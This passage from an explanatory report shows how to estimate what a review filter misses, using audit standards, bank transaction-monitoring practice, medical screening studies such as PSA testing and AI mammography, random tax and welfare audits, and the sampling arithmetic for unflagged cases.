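In Cook's simulation, a classifier's AUC was 0.83 on random cases but only 0.72 on the half of the cases it had ranked highest. In a test on real data, a model that predicted which white wines experts would rate as good had an AUC of 0.83 on all the test wines and 0.60 on the half it ranked highest. Leaving out the low-scoring cases removes many that are easy to tell apart, so the classifier looks worse at ranking than it is.

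Cook proves, however, that at any fixed threshold the same selection makes recall look better and specificity look worse. The insurer's 10,000 highest-scoring flags contain 4,000 errors, so a higher threshold that flags only those claims catches 80% of the errors reviewers know about, but only 27% of the 14,800 actual errors. It passes 9,000 of the 15,000 correct claims that people read, so its specificity appears to be 60%, while across all claims it is above 99%. An insurer could therefore underestimate its filter's ranking and greatly overestimate its recall from the same data.

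The distortion is less predictable when a classifier other than the one being tested chose the cases. In one of Cook's simulations, a classifier with a true AUC of 0.83 scored 0.94 on cases chosen by an equally good but unrelated classifier. In another, where the two were related, it scored 0.68. Testing a proposed filter on the old filter's flags can therefore mislead. The old filter would score 0.72 on those cases, and an equally good but unrelated new one would score 0.94.

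Cook's correction assumes that the classifier's scores and the underlying tendency to be a positive case follow a joint bell-shaped distribution. It estimates that distribution from the chosen cases and uses it to draw the full curve. It worked well on the wine data, where the estimated AUC was 0.81 even though the scores were not bell-shaped. But the experts had rated half the wines, while the insurer has read only 2% of its claims. The insurer would have to extend the estimated distribution to the other 98%, with no way to check its shape there.

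### Why precision can rise while recall falls

Suppose the insurer adopts the higher threshold. The 10,000 flags it drops contain 1,000 errors.

| | Old threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged claims | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors found | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Precision | 25% | 40% |
| Error rate on the dashboard | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Errors that pass unread | 9,800 | 10,800 |
| Recall | 34% | 27% |

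The dashboard shows better precision and fewer errors, and reviewers have half as much to read, but another 1,000 wrong claims go through each month. Precision rises whenever the cases no longer flagged have a lower error rate than flagged cases overall, and recall falls whenever any of them contain errors. Most attempts to cut false alarms meet both conditions.

Precision can also rise even if the filter doesn't change. If an update to the AI system adds 1,000 errors of a kind the filter recognises, and these replace false alarms among the 20,000 flags, precision rises to 30%. If the update also adds 9,800 errors of a kind the filter can't recognise, recall drops to 23%.

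The insurer can still use the flags to work out how recall changed. People had read the dropped claims under the old threshold, so the insurer knows that the higher one catches 4,000 of the 5,000 errors the filter used to catch. Recall on those claims therefore falls by exactly a fifth, whether it started at 96% or 34%. If people have read everything that either of two filters flags, the flags are enough to calculate the ratio of the filters' recall, though not the recall of either one.

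Liu and colleagues use a related idea to compare algorithms. They assume that the current algorithm is right about every case with a missing label, which is the least favourable assumption for a new algorithm. If the new one still performs better, it does so whatever the missing labels are. Their theorem requires some known outcomes of both kinds for every type of case, which the insurer lacks, but a simple version of the argument works without them. If a proposed filter flags 12,000 of the 20,000 claims that people have read, including all 5,000 known errors, and no others, it catches the same errors as the old filter with 8,000 fewer false alarms. If it also flags claims that the old filter passed, the insurer can't compare the two until someone reads those claims.

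## Unflagged items in auditing and fraud detection

Auditors and banks worked from lists of exceptions long before anyone monitored AI systems, and both have had to decide how to handle the items left off those lists. Auditing standards forbid auditors from assuming that the rest of a ledger resembles the items they picked out, and sometimes require them to test the rest too. Banks looking for money laundering rely on a weaker check, in which staff examine cases just below the alert threshold.

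### Three ways to choose what to test

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US public companies. Under its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, an auditor can test every item in an account, select specific items, or take a sample.

Testing every item makes sense when an account has only a few large entries, or when software can check every item. Selecting specific items means testing, for example, those that exceed a set value, look suspicious or have a history of error. Sampling means testing some of the items to judge the whole account.

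The items a filter flags are specific items, because the filter picks them for a characteristic. *AS 1105* states that results from such items "cannot be projected to the entire population". The insurer found that 25% of its flagged claims were wrong, but an auditor couldn't conclude that 25% of all claims are wrong. Even if every flagged claim had been correct, the auditor couldn't conclude that the unflagged claims were correct.

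The insurer's filter scanned all million claims, but it tested them only for what it was set to check. If it compares each payment with the policy limit, it tests every claim for payments above the limit, but not for whether the damage happened. The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, warns that an auditor can apply a procedure to every transaction and still miss a serious misstatement, either because the procedure is unsuitable or because the auditor fails to recognise the error. For example, asking customers to confirm the debts on a company's books won't reveal debts missing from the books.

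### What an auditor may project

An auditor who wants to draw conclusions about untested items needs a sample that represents them. *AS 2315* therefore says that every item should have an opportunity to be selected. The auditor then projects the errors in the sample to the whole population. In the standard's example, an auditor tests every twentieth item in a population of 1,000 and finds overstatements of $3,000. Since the sample is a twentieth of the population, the auditor projects a total overstatement of $60,000.

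Auditors leave items they examine in full out of the sample and add any errors in them to the projection afterwards. The insurer would likewise count the 5,000 errors among the flagged claims and estimate the rest from a separate sample. If staff read 1,000 unflagged claims drawn at random and found 10 errors, they would project 9,800 errors among the 980,000 unflagged claims, for a total of 14,800. If they instead pooled all 21,000 claims they had read, they would get an error rate of 24% and project about 239,000 errors.

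The auditor compares the total with the largest misstatement that the accounts could contain without misleading investors. If that limit is $50,000 for a $1 million account, *AS 2315* treats a projected misstatement of $10,000 as reasonably safe, but not one close to $50,000, because the sample may by chance contain proportionally fewer errors than the whole account.

The list the auditor samples from also matters. A sample of recorded sales can't reveal sales that nobody recorded, so *AS 2315* suggests sampling shipping documents instead. An AI company that samples only its monitoring logs likewise misses traffic that never reached the monitor.

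The standard accepts random selection, but it also accepts "haphazard" selection, in which a person picks items without any deliberate pattern. Someone picking claims this way may favour short, simple files without noticing, and nobody can say afterwards what chance each claim had of being picked. A reviewer who wants to estimate an error rate should let a computer draw the sample at random.

International standards take a similar approach. The FRC, which regulates auditors in the UK, notes that the UK version of ISA 500 lists the same three ways of selecting items. Its inspectors have also criticised audit firms for recording too little about how they chose their sample sizes. Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, publishes a counterpart to ISA 530 that requires auditors to project the misstatements in a sample to the population. Auditors may treat a misstatement as a one-off only in "extremely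 rare circumstances", and must first do extra work to become highly certain that it doesn't represent the population. The same rule would be useful in a review of AI outputs, where it is tempting to dismiss an awkward error as a fluke.

### When software filters the whole ledger

Auditors now use software that can search all of a company's sales for those above a certain sum, those that particular employees processed, or those whose shipping date doesn't match the invoice. A search may return dozens or hundreds of items. The PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) set out what the auditor must do next. They apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025), so for most companies they first cover the 2026 accounts.

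The auditor must investigate whether the exceptions, individually or together, point to a misstatement or a weakness in the company's controls. Sometimes the auditor can investigate them as a group. For instance, if differences between invoices and payments all came from changes in exchange rates, it may be reasonable to check that common explanation rather than each difference.

The amendments also require an auditor who has tested specific items to determine whether there is a "reasonable possibility" that the remaining items contain a material misstatement, meaning one large enough to matter to investors. If there is, the auditor must test those items too. The PCAOB describes this as a reminder of an existing duty.

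The auditor has to consider the combined effect of small errors. Suppose each of the insurer's 9,800 missed errors was a $500 overpayment to a customer. No single overpayment would matter to investors, but together they would cost $4.9 million a month, or almost $59 million a year. Whether that is material depends on the size of the insurer.

Some commenters on the draft asked whether an auditor has done enough when software checks a whole population and finds no exceptions. The PCAOB declined to give a general answer because circumstances vary, but it gave the example of software that matches the quantities a company invoiced to the quantities it shipped. Even after that check, the auditor may need to examine a sample of documents from outside the company, such as customers' purchase orders. The invoice and shipping figures both come from the company's own records, so they could agree and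 still be wrong.

The duty to test the remaining items depends on the auditor's judgement, so an auditor who wrongly believes those items are safe doesn't have to test them. The duty also covers only financial misstatements. If the insurer's AI system wrongly refused 50 seriously ill customers, the sums might be too small to affect the accounts, but the errors would matter a great deal to the customers. Anyone applying the rule to a review of AI outputs would need to decide separately which errors are serious enough to look for.

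There is less evidence on how auditors cope when software flags too many exceptions. The PCAOB cites an experimental paper by Barr-Pulliam and colleagues (2023), *Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions*, on how false positives and rewards for scepticism affect auditors. The PCAOB cautions that such experiments rest on hypothetical choices and may not reflect real audits. Its inspectors have also found audits in which the auditors failed to evaluate some flagged items properly, but the PCAOB doesn't say whether those auditors had too many to handle.

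### Alert queues in banks

Banks often judge their monitoring software by its alert-to-report ratio, the share of alerts that end in a suspicious activity report to the authorities. In its *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I*, the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, criticises this ratio and similar measures because they count reports regardless of how useful they are.

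The ratio is a kind of precision that counts reports instead of confirmed errors. If a bank files 1,000 reports from 20,000 alerts, its ratio is 5%. The ratio does not measure money laundering in transactions that raised no alert, and the bank can improve it without catching anyone else. If investigators became more cautious and filed reports on another 1,000 of the same alerts, the ratio would double to 10%. According to the Wolfsberg Group, banks have gradually lowered their threshold for filing. An extra report protects a bank from criticism by its regulator but is unlikely to help the police.

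A report also doesn't prove that a crime took place. Deloitte's *Optimizing rule-based transaction monitoring systems*, a white paper written mainly for German banks, says that some transactions are clearly legitimate and some are clearly suspicious, but many fall in between and no definitive test can classify them. Few countries make banks share details of suspicious transactions, so a bank normally knows only about the ones it identified itself. A model that learns from these cases has very few examples of suspicious activity. Card-fraud models trained on investigated alerts similarly lack examples of fraud that was never flagged.

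The Wolfsberg Group suggests checking whether the software missed cases that led to suspicious activity reports from other sources, such as branch staff. This takes little effort and finds real misses. But like OpenAI's comparison with its employees' reports, it covers only cases that someone happened to notice, so the number of misses it finds is a minimum.

Supervisors expect banks to check what their filters let through. In *Automated Transaction Monitoring* (2021), the central bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) tells banks to test their thresholds periodically and have someone independently validate that the system works. The validation should also confirm that any tools used to cut false positives aren't suppressing activity the bank ought to report. This precaution is sensible for the kind of model Deloitte describes, which learns from past investigations to suppress alerts that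 investigators would probably dismiss. But in its section on automated monitoring, the central bank doesn't tell banks to randomly sample transactions that raised no alert.

### Testing below the line

Banks usually test their thresholds in two ways. In above-the-line testing, staff work out which suspicious cases they would miss if they raised a threshold. They can do this with alerts they have already investigated, just as the insurer could count the known errors a higher threshold would miss.

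Below-the-line testing requires people to look at unflagged cases. Staff temporarily lower the threshold, and analysts review the extra alerts. If some of them warrant a suspicious activity report, the bank may lower the threshold permanently. It would then have to pay for more investigations, and Deloitte warns that the wish to keep costs down could influence how analysts judge the extra alerts.

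Oracle's *Evaluating and Improving Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2023) describes several problems with how banks test transactions below their alert thresholds. Oracle sells an alternative, so it has a reason to be critical, but the problems are plausible. Many banks choose how far to lower the threshold arbitrarily, in steps of $5,000 or $10,000. They also test each rule separately, although a launderer could exploit a gap between rules that look fine on their own.

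Some banks skip the test when alerts just above the threshold don't lead to reports. Oracle points out that this is risky for rules aimed at rare crimes such as terrorist financing. Those rules may seldom produce a useful alert, but a bank still needs to know what they miss.

Even a well-run test covers only cases that nearly triggered the rule. Suppose a rule flags cash deposits above $10,000, and a bank tests it by lowering the threshold to $9,000. The test could expose a customer who repeatedly deposits $9,500, but not one who deposits $3,000 every few days, or one who moves criminal money by wire transfer and never deposits cash. No cash threshold would catch the wire transfers, because the rule doesn't measure them.

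The Wolfsberg Group thinks that small adjustments, such as lowering a threshold by 10%, are unlikely to improve detection much. It recommends using below-the-line reviews to test new models instead. These could find cases that the old rules would miss at any threshold. But analysts would still see only the cases that the new model selected, so they couldn't estimate how many cases both systems missed.

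### The insurer's near misses

Suppose the insurer's filter scores each claim, and 80,000 of the unflagged claims score just below the threshold while the other 900,000 score much lower. The 9,800 missed errors are split between the two groups.

| Claims | Number | Errors | Error rate | Claims read per error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20,000 | 5,000 | 25% | 4 |
| Near the threshold | 80,000 | 4,800 | 6% | 17 |
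| Far below it | 900,000 | 5,000 | 0.56% | 180 |

The insurer runs a below-the-line test by reading 500 randomly chosen claims from the near group. It finds about 30 errors (6%) and correctly estimates that the whole group contains about 4,800 errors. It then lowers the threshold so that the filter flags the near group too.

| | Old threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged claims | 20,000 | 100,000 |
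| Errors found | 5,000 | 9,800 |
| Precision | 25% | 9.8% |
| Recall | 34% | 66% |
| Errors that pass unread | 9,800 | 5,000 |

This is a big improvement, although staff have five times as many claims to read. The test worked well for deciding whether to lower the threshold, but it didn't measure recall. Recall at the lower threshold would be over 99% if the far group had contained 50 errors, but only 16% if it had contained 50,000. The test would have given the same result either way, because nobody read any claims from the far group.

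The insurer could easily misuse the result. Assuming that the near group contained all the missed errors would put the original filter's recall at 51%, and applying the near group's 6% error rate to all 980,000 unflagged claims would put it at about 8%. The true figure is 34%. The rule in *AS 2315* prevents both mistakes, because the sample came from the near group and does not measure the error rate in the other 900,000 claims.

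Repeating the test below the new threshold may not help. Suppose the next 80,000 claims contain only 80 errors. Staff would read 1,000 claims on average to find each error, so the insurer would reasonably stop lowering the threshold. But the remaining 820,000 claims would still contain 4,920 errors, which could happen if those errors leave no trace in the file.

### When far cases are cheap to ignore

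People who run these systems can reply that it isn't worth looking for errors so far below the threshold. The Wolfsberg Group makes a similar argument, saying that a monitoring system designed to catch every past case is likely to be ineffective. It wants banks to concentrate on risks they have observed, partly because the authorities may already be receiving more reports than they can analyse.

The insurer's figures support this reply. Suppose it costs $10 to read a claim, and each error found saves $500. Finding an error costs $40 among the flagged claims and about $167 in the near group, so reading both is worthwhile. In the far group, finding an error costs $1,800, so reading all 900,000 claims would cost $9 million a month and save only $2.5 million.

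At these prices, reading a group of claims pays for itself only if more than 2% of them are wrong, since $10 is 2% of $500. The far group's rate is 0.56%, so the insurer is right not to read it all, but in practice it wouldn't know that rate. If the rate were 3%, the far group would contain 27,000 errors, and leaving it unread would be an expensive mistake. The insurer therefore has good reason to check the rate by reading a random sample of far claims. A sample of 2,000 would cost $20,000.

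The reply also holds only if errors in the far group cost no more than the others. If each error there cost $5,000, reading the group would pay for itself at any error rate above 0.2%. Insurers can often estimate the cost of a mistaken payment, but Deloitte says banks find it very hard to do the same for a missed suspicious transaction. A bank may therefore have no sound basis for saying that ignoring its far cases costs little.

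Finding one error can also be worth much more than $500 if many errors share a cause, as in the stock system Ackoff examined. If one faulty instruction to the AI system caused all 5,000 errors in the far group, a reviewer who read a few of them might find the instruction, and the insurer could then prevent the rest without reading another claim.

A low error rate may not last if people are trying to avoid detection. A launderer who learns that a bank checks only cases near its thresholds can stay well below them. Oracle proposes having an AI system play the launderer and look for ways to move money without triggering an alert. This can reveal a gap before criminals use it, but it can't show how many real customers are already evading alerts.

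The Wolfsberg Group's advice to concentrate on observed risks has a similar problem, because what a bank observes depends largely on where it looks. The group partly allows for this by recommending that banks also learn from law-enforcement requests and do exploratory analysis. Some tax authorities go further and audit a random sample of returns, including ones that raised no suspicion.

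## What checks of unflagged cases have found

People who examined cases that a filter passed have found error rates from one in seven to one in nearly 6,000. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where a biopsy or a second reader can show what a test missed. Tax and welfare agencies have also checked claims at random, which helped show which people their filters wrongly singled out.

### Prostate cancers below the alarm level

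A common blood test for prostate cancer measures prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein the prostate produces. Cronin and Vickers use PSA as a typical example of verification bias because doctors usually recommended a biopsy to patients only if their PSA level was above 4 nanograms per millilitre.

The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial, a drug trial, showed how common cancer was below that level. Thompson, Pauler and colleagues (2004), in *Prevalence of prostate cancer among men with a prostate-specific antigen level*, describe the 9,459 men in the trial who took a placebo and had a PSA test and a rectal examination every year. After seven years, 2,950 men who had never had an abnormal result on either test had a biopsy. The biopsies found cancer in 449 of them (15.2%).

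| PSA level (nanograms per millilitre) | Share of men with cancer |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | 6.6% |
| 0.6 to 1.0 | 10.1% |
| 1.1 to 2.0 | 17.0% |
| 2.1 to 3.0 | 23.9% |
| 3.1 to 4.0 | 26.9% |

PSA levels do help predict cancer, which was four times as common in the top group as in the bottom one, but every group had some cases. A below-the-line test of men with levels from 3.1 to 4.0 would have found cancer in 27% of them, far above the rate for all unflagged men. It also would not have shown that one in 15 men with the lowest levels had cancer.

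Of the 3,568 men eligible for the final biopsy, 618 did not have one. By Manski's method, the cancer rate among all 3,568 was between 13% (if none of the 618 had cancer) and 30% (if all of them did). Men needed a PSA of 3.0 or less to join the trial, and the 2,950 do not include those whose results became abnormal during it. The 15% therefore describes men with years of normal results and may not apply to men having a first test.

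Most of the cancers were probably not dangerous. Pathologists grade prostate tumours by how they look under a microscope, and only 67 of the 449 had a score that counts as high-grade. Those 67 were 2.3% of the men who had a biopsy. The high-grade rate rose with PSA, from about 0.8% of men in the lowest group to 6.7% in the highest. According to Zepf's summary in *Tips from Other Journals*, an editorial published with the results pointed out that autopsies had already shown prostate cancer to be common, and added that cancers in men with low PSA are less likely to matter clinically and that finding them earlier may not help.

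The unflagged error rate for the same biopsies is therefore 15% if any cancer counts as a miss and 2.3% if only high-grade cancer does. Even by the narrower definition, one man in 44 had a potentially serious cancer after seven years of reassuring tests.

A year earlier, Rinaa Punglia of Harvard Medical School and her colleagues had estimated the test's recall without biopsying every man. According to HealthDay's *Many Prostate Cancers Missed*, they studied 6,691 men who had PSA screening between 1995 and 2001, of whom 705 had a biopsy. After correcting mathematically for verification bias, they concluded that a threshold of 4.1 would miss 82% of cancers in men under 60 and 65% in older men, which puts recall at 18% and 35%. Their correction, like the Begg-Greenes formula, depends on assumptions about the men who had no biopsy, but the trial's biopsies later confirmed that cancer was common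 among men with normal results.

Another way to count misses is to wait for them to cause symptoms. Doctors call a cancer found between two screening rounds an interval cancer. *Sojourn-time-corrected receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC) for prostate specific antigen (PSA) test* reports a recall of 86.3% at a threshold of 4 when only observed interval cancers count as misses. Recall falls to 55.4% when the count also includes an estimate of missed cancers that had not yet caused symptoms. These men came from a different population from Punglia's, so the definition of a miss can't explain the whole gap between 55% and her figures. Still, published estimates of the PSA test's recall range from 18% to 86%.

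### Mammograms that an AI cleared

The best result for a filter comes from breast screening in Germany, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. An AI system from the company Vara scored every scan and tagged 57% of them as normal, but radiologists still read those scans. The researchers could therefore fill in the row that the insurer has to leave empty:

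| | Cancer found | No cancer found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not tagged normal | 2,836 | 196,927 | 199,763 |
| Tagged normal | 45 | 262,010 | 262,055 |
| All scans | 2,881 | 458,937 | 461,818 |

The AI tagged as normal 45 of the 2,881 cancers that people found, so its sensitivity was 98.4%. The tag was wrong for 0.017% of the scans that received it, or about one in 5,800. Radiologists called back 3,067 women whose scans had the tag, so finding those 45 cancers also meant causing worry to about 3,000 women who did not have cancer.

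Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans that Vara's software tagged as normal. Radiologists using the software would have missed 20 of the cancers they found. But the software also warned them when they passed a scan it rated highly suspicious, and those warnings led them to find 204 cancers they would otherwise have missed. Even without the 20, Eisemann and colleagues estimate that the group with AI support would have found 16.7% more cancers per woman screened than the group without it, and would have called back 15% fewer women. This is strong evidence that people could safely have spent less time on the unflagged scans.

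The 45 is a minimum because it leaves out any cancer that both the AI and the radiologists missed. Counting those takes two to three years of follow-up, which the researchers had not finished.

Some radiologists also saw how the AI had classified a scan before they read it. Those who did found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans tagged as normal, or 1.3 per 10,000. Those who didn't found 25 among 107,164, or 2.3 per 10,000. The tag may have made radiologists less careful. When they used the AI software, they spent a median of 16 seconds on a scan tagged as normal, compared with 30 seconds on one that had no tag or warning. But radiologists chose which scans to read with the software, and the numbers of cancers are small enough that chance could explain some of the difference. If the first group had found cancers at the second group's rate, it would have found about 36 instead of 20. The AI's recall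 would then drop only to 97.9%, so the conclusion would still be favourable. Another reason for some caution is that the authors' affiliations include the company Vara.

The Swedish MASAI trial followed women up for interval cancers. It randomly assigned 105,915 women to ordinary double reading or to screening in which an AI decided whether one or two radiologists read each scan, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could easily be chance, but the trial gives good reason to think that removing the second reader for low-risk scans did no harm. It can't show what would happen with no reader at all, because at least one radiologist read every scan.

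Vara's AI now has European certification to clear the most clearly normal scans without a radiologist, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. The company says that a monitoring system tracks equipment changes and daily performance signals, and returns a site to full human reading if these move outside set limits. This could catch a sudden fault, but a cancer like the 45 in the German study would be missed at screening and could be found only later, as an interval cancer or in the next round. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of work published from 2015 to 2025, concludes that nobody has yet produced the evidence needed to let AI replace the radiologist.

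### Skin lesions that an AI cleared

DERM, an AI product from the London company Skin Analytics, assesses images of suspicious skin lesions, and clinics can use it to discharge patients whose lesions it rates as benign. In *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues studied 116,419 lesions from patients seen between December 2023 and November 2025. They had a dermatologist also review every lesion to avoid verification bias.

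DERM caught about 97% of the 1,889 confirmed melanomas and missed about 59. Only about 0.1% of the lesions it cleared were melanomas, and 0.5% were skin cancers of any kind. The 0.1% figure can reassure a patient whose lesion DERM has cleared, but a hospital planning for missed melanomas needs to know that there were about 59.

More than 26,000 of the lesions (22.5%) had no confirmed outcome. For benign lesions that nobody biopsied, the researchers accepted the dermatologist's diagnosis, so a cancer that both DERM and the dermatologist missed would count as a correct result. All the authors work for the manufacturer.

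An earlier report commissioned by NHS England compared DERM with dermatologists. According to Health Tech World's *AI shown to outperform human experts for skin cancer detection* (2024), 99.8% of the lesions that DERM cleared were free of cancer, compared with 98.9% for dermatologists seeing patients face to face. Skin Analytics says the report drew on 33,693 lesions that DERM assessed in practice and on a review of published studies of dermatologists. This weakens the comparison, because if cancer was more common among the patients in those studies, the dermatologists would have a lower figure even if they were just as good at spotting it.

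NICE advises the NHS on treatments and technology. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), it allows the NHS to use DERM while researchers collect more evidence, and asks for steps to reduce the risk of missed or delayed diagnoses. Lay members of its committee had been concerned about early use of AI without a professional's review, since a missed skin cancer can kill.

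DermEngine's *Can AI help skin cancer pathways maintain high sensitivity* (2026) reports that DermDx, a rival to DERM made by MetaOptima, caught 296 of 298 confirmed skin cancers in a blinded NHS study of 1,024 lesions. Its recall of 99.3% is higher than DERM's, but with only two misses, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 97.6% to 99.9%, so the result doesn't establish that DermDx is better.

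### Random audits of tax returns

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses automated systems to pick tax returns that look likely to need correction. Its National Research Program also audits a random sample of returns line by line, including some that those systems did not pick.

The random audits proved useful for studying fairness. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, even though it selects returns without regard to race. The result is a range because the IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers had to estimate it. The data covered more than 148 million returns and about 780,000 audits for the 2014 tax year, according to Accounting Today's *Study finds Black Americans more likely to face IRS tax audits*.

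Much of the gap came from audits of people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. Black taxpayers made 21% of those claims but faced 43% of the audits, according to The Washington Times (2023). A Black claimant was therefore about 2.8 times as likely to be audited as a non-Black claimant.

That doesn't prove that the IRS chose badly, because a good filter would have flagged more Black claimants if they had made more errors. The targeted audits covered only the people the filter had picked, so they couldn't show whether Black claimants made more errors. Procedurally Taxing's *Racial Disparities in IRS Audits* explains that the researchers therefore used random audits of people claiming the credit to model who was likely to underreport. CSSP, a US social-policy organisation, reports that differences in underreporting, income, family size or household structure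 did not account for the gap. It adds that the IRS commissioner at the time, Daniel Werfel, confirmed the findings and promised changes.

A filter can go wrong in this way while doing its assigned job well. The tax authority has to decide which kind of underreporting the filter should look for, and *Audit Disparities* treats this as a policy choice. That choice affects who bears the burden of an audit. The IRS typically freezes the refunds of the lowest-income taxpayers while it audits them, and an audit can also discourage people from claiming benefits they qualify for.

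### Sweden's welfare fraud model

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used machine learning to score hundreds of thousands of people who applied for benefits, and investigated those with high scores. The system dates from at least 2013, according to Amnesty International. Caseworkers gave some of the flagged people an ordinary check, which allows for honest mistakes. Others were referred to a "control" department that handles suspected crime.

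Lighthouse Reports (2024), an investigative newsroom, says that the agency refused to confirm whether it had trained its models on random samples, or to disclose how many people the models had flagged. But Lighthouse and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet obtained unpublished data on one of the models. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* reports that random sampling showed women made no more mistakes on their applications than men, yet the model was more than 1.5 times as likely to select women.

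The random sample showed that women and men made mistakes at equal rates, so the agency can't say it flagged more women because more women made mistakes. Without that sample, its own investigations might have seemed to support this explanation, since checking more women finds more women's mistakes. The equal rates alone don't prove that the model was unfair, because women's mistakes might have been easier to predict. A thorough test therefore also compares how often flagged men and flagged women had made a mistake.

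Sweden's data protection authority took up the case in June 2025, and the agency then stopped using the model, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. A test like this had been possible for as long as the random sample existed, but journalists were the first to publish one.

### Why one filter's miss rate doesn't fit another

In all these examples, people could find the truth without relying on the filter, such as through a biopsy or a line-by-line audit. Anthropic had no such independent check when it re-scanned its contractor traffic with a newer model. The checks in these examples also covered cases the filter rated as safe, as well as those it almost flagged. Any organisation can copy those two features, but it can't assume the resulting numbers apply to its own filter.

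The unflagged error rate depends heavily on how common errors are to begin with. Suppose a filter always catches 97% of errors and passes 80% of correct cases. This is what happens to it in three sets of 10,000 cases:

| Share of all cases that are errors | Errors passed | Correct cases passed | Unflagged error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 7,920 | 0.04% |
| 10% | 30 | 7,200 | 0.4% |
| 30% | 90 | 5,600 | 1.6% |

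The filter is equally good in every row, but the error rate among unflagged cases is about 40 times as high in the last row as in the first.

Recall also depends on the threshold. Vara's AI had a recall of 98.4% while leaving 43% of the scans for people to examine, whereas the insurer's filter leaves 2% of claims. A filter that flags nearly half of all cases will usually miss much less than one that flags only as many as a small team can review, so the insurer has no reason to expect a recall anywhere near 98% based on the German result.

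Recall can vary a lot even among systems that do the same job. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* puts the average AUC of mammography AI at about 0.89, with an expected range of 0.73 to 0.96 in a new setting. Neither the year of publication nor the type of study explained the spread. The paper therefore advises screening programmes to test an AI on their own patients before relying on it. A product can also change while keeping its name. Vara updated its AI models three times during the German study.

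Unlike tumours, money launderers can adapt to the filter's threshold, so last year's miss rate may be wrong this year, even for the same filter at the same bank.

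## Drawing a random sample of unflagged cases and estimating the misses

An organisation that wants to know what its own filter misses has to have people examine cases the filter passed. In a random audit, chance decides which ones. The insurer could run one in five steps:

1. List every unflagged claim, including any that the filter never scanned. The list should come from the insurer's record of settled claims, not from the filter's log.
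2. Have a computer draw claims from the list at random, and record each claim's inclusion probability, which is its chance of entering the sample.
3. Have people judge every claim in the sample by the standard they use for flagged claims.
4. Estimate the number of missed errors, with a range that allows for the luck of the draw.
5. Act on the result, following rules that managers chose before they saw it.

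Staff must not replace a sampled claim that is difficult to review with an easier one. If 20 of 1,000 sampled files are missing and reviewers find 10 errors in the other 980, the sample contains between 10 and 30 errors. Replacing the missing files with 20 complete ones would hide that uncertainty, and the files may be missing for the same reason that the claims went wrong.

### What a sample of 1,000 shows

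As the auditing example showed, 10 errors in a random sample of 1,000 unflagged claims project to 9,800 missed errors in all. Another sample might have contained 6 errors or 15, so the insurer also needs an interval. As before, we assume that people judge every claim correctly.

A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in at least 95% of samples. If a sample of 1,000 contains 10 errors, the usual exact method sets the lower limit at the error rate that would give a 2.5% chance of finding 10 or more errors, and the upper limit at the rate that would give a 2.5% chance of finding 10 or fewer. In Excel, these limits are BETA.INV(0.025, 10, 991) and BETA.INV(0.975, 11, 990).

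| | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged error rate | 1.0% | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| Missed errors | 9,800 | 4,700 to 17,900 |
| Recall | 34% | 22% to 52% |
| Error rate, all claims | 1.48% | 0.97% to 2.29% |

The interval for recall is wide, but without the sample the insurer would know only that recall was between 0.5% and 100%. Even the lowest plausible error rate for all claims is almost twice the 0.5% shown on the dashboard. Reviewing the sample costs $10,000, at $10 a claim.

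A larger sample narrows the range, though slowly. To halve the width, people have to read about four times as many claims.

| Claims read | Errors found | Missed errors (95% interval) | Recall (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 4,700 to 17,900 | 22% to 52% |
| 4,000 | 40 | 7,000 to 13,300 | 27% to 42% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 8,000 to 11,900 | 30% to 39% |

The insurer could reach a sample of 10,000 by combining ten monthly samples of 1,000, provided the AI system, the filter and the mix of claims stayed much the same. The total number of unflagged claims hardly affects the precision of the estimate. A random 1,000 from 980 million claims would give practically the same interval for the error rate as a random 1,000 from 980,000.

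### A sample with no errors

Even if people find no errors in the 1,000 claims, the filter may have missed some elsewhere. By the rule of three, when n random cases contain no errors, the error rate is probably below 3 ÷ n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* explained the rule to doctors. Drug-safety specialists still use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

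The rule comes from a short calculation. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n random cases are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

A clean sample of 1,000 claims gives a limit of 0.3%. The insurer could still have missed up to 2,940 errors, so its recall is probably at least 63%. Some tools, like a statistics page from the University of York, use a 2.5% chance instead of 5%, which raises the limit to about 3.7 ÷ n. The insurer's recall would then be at least 58%.

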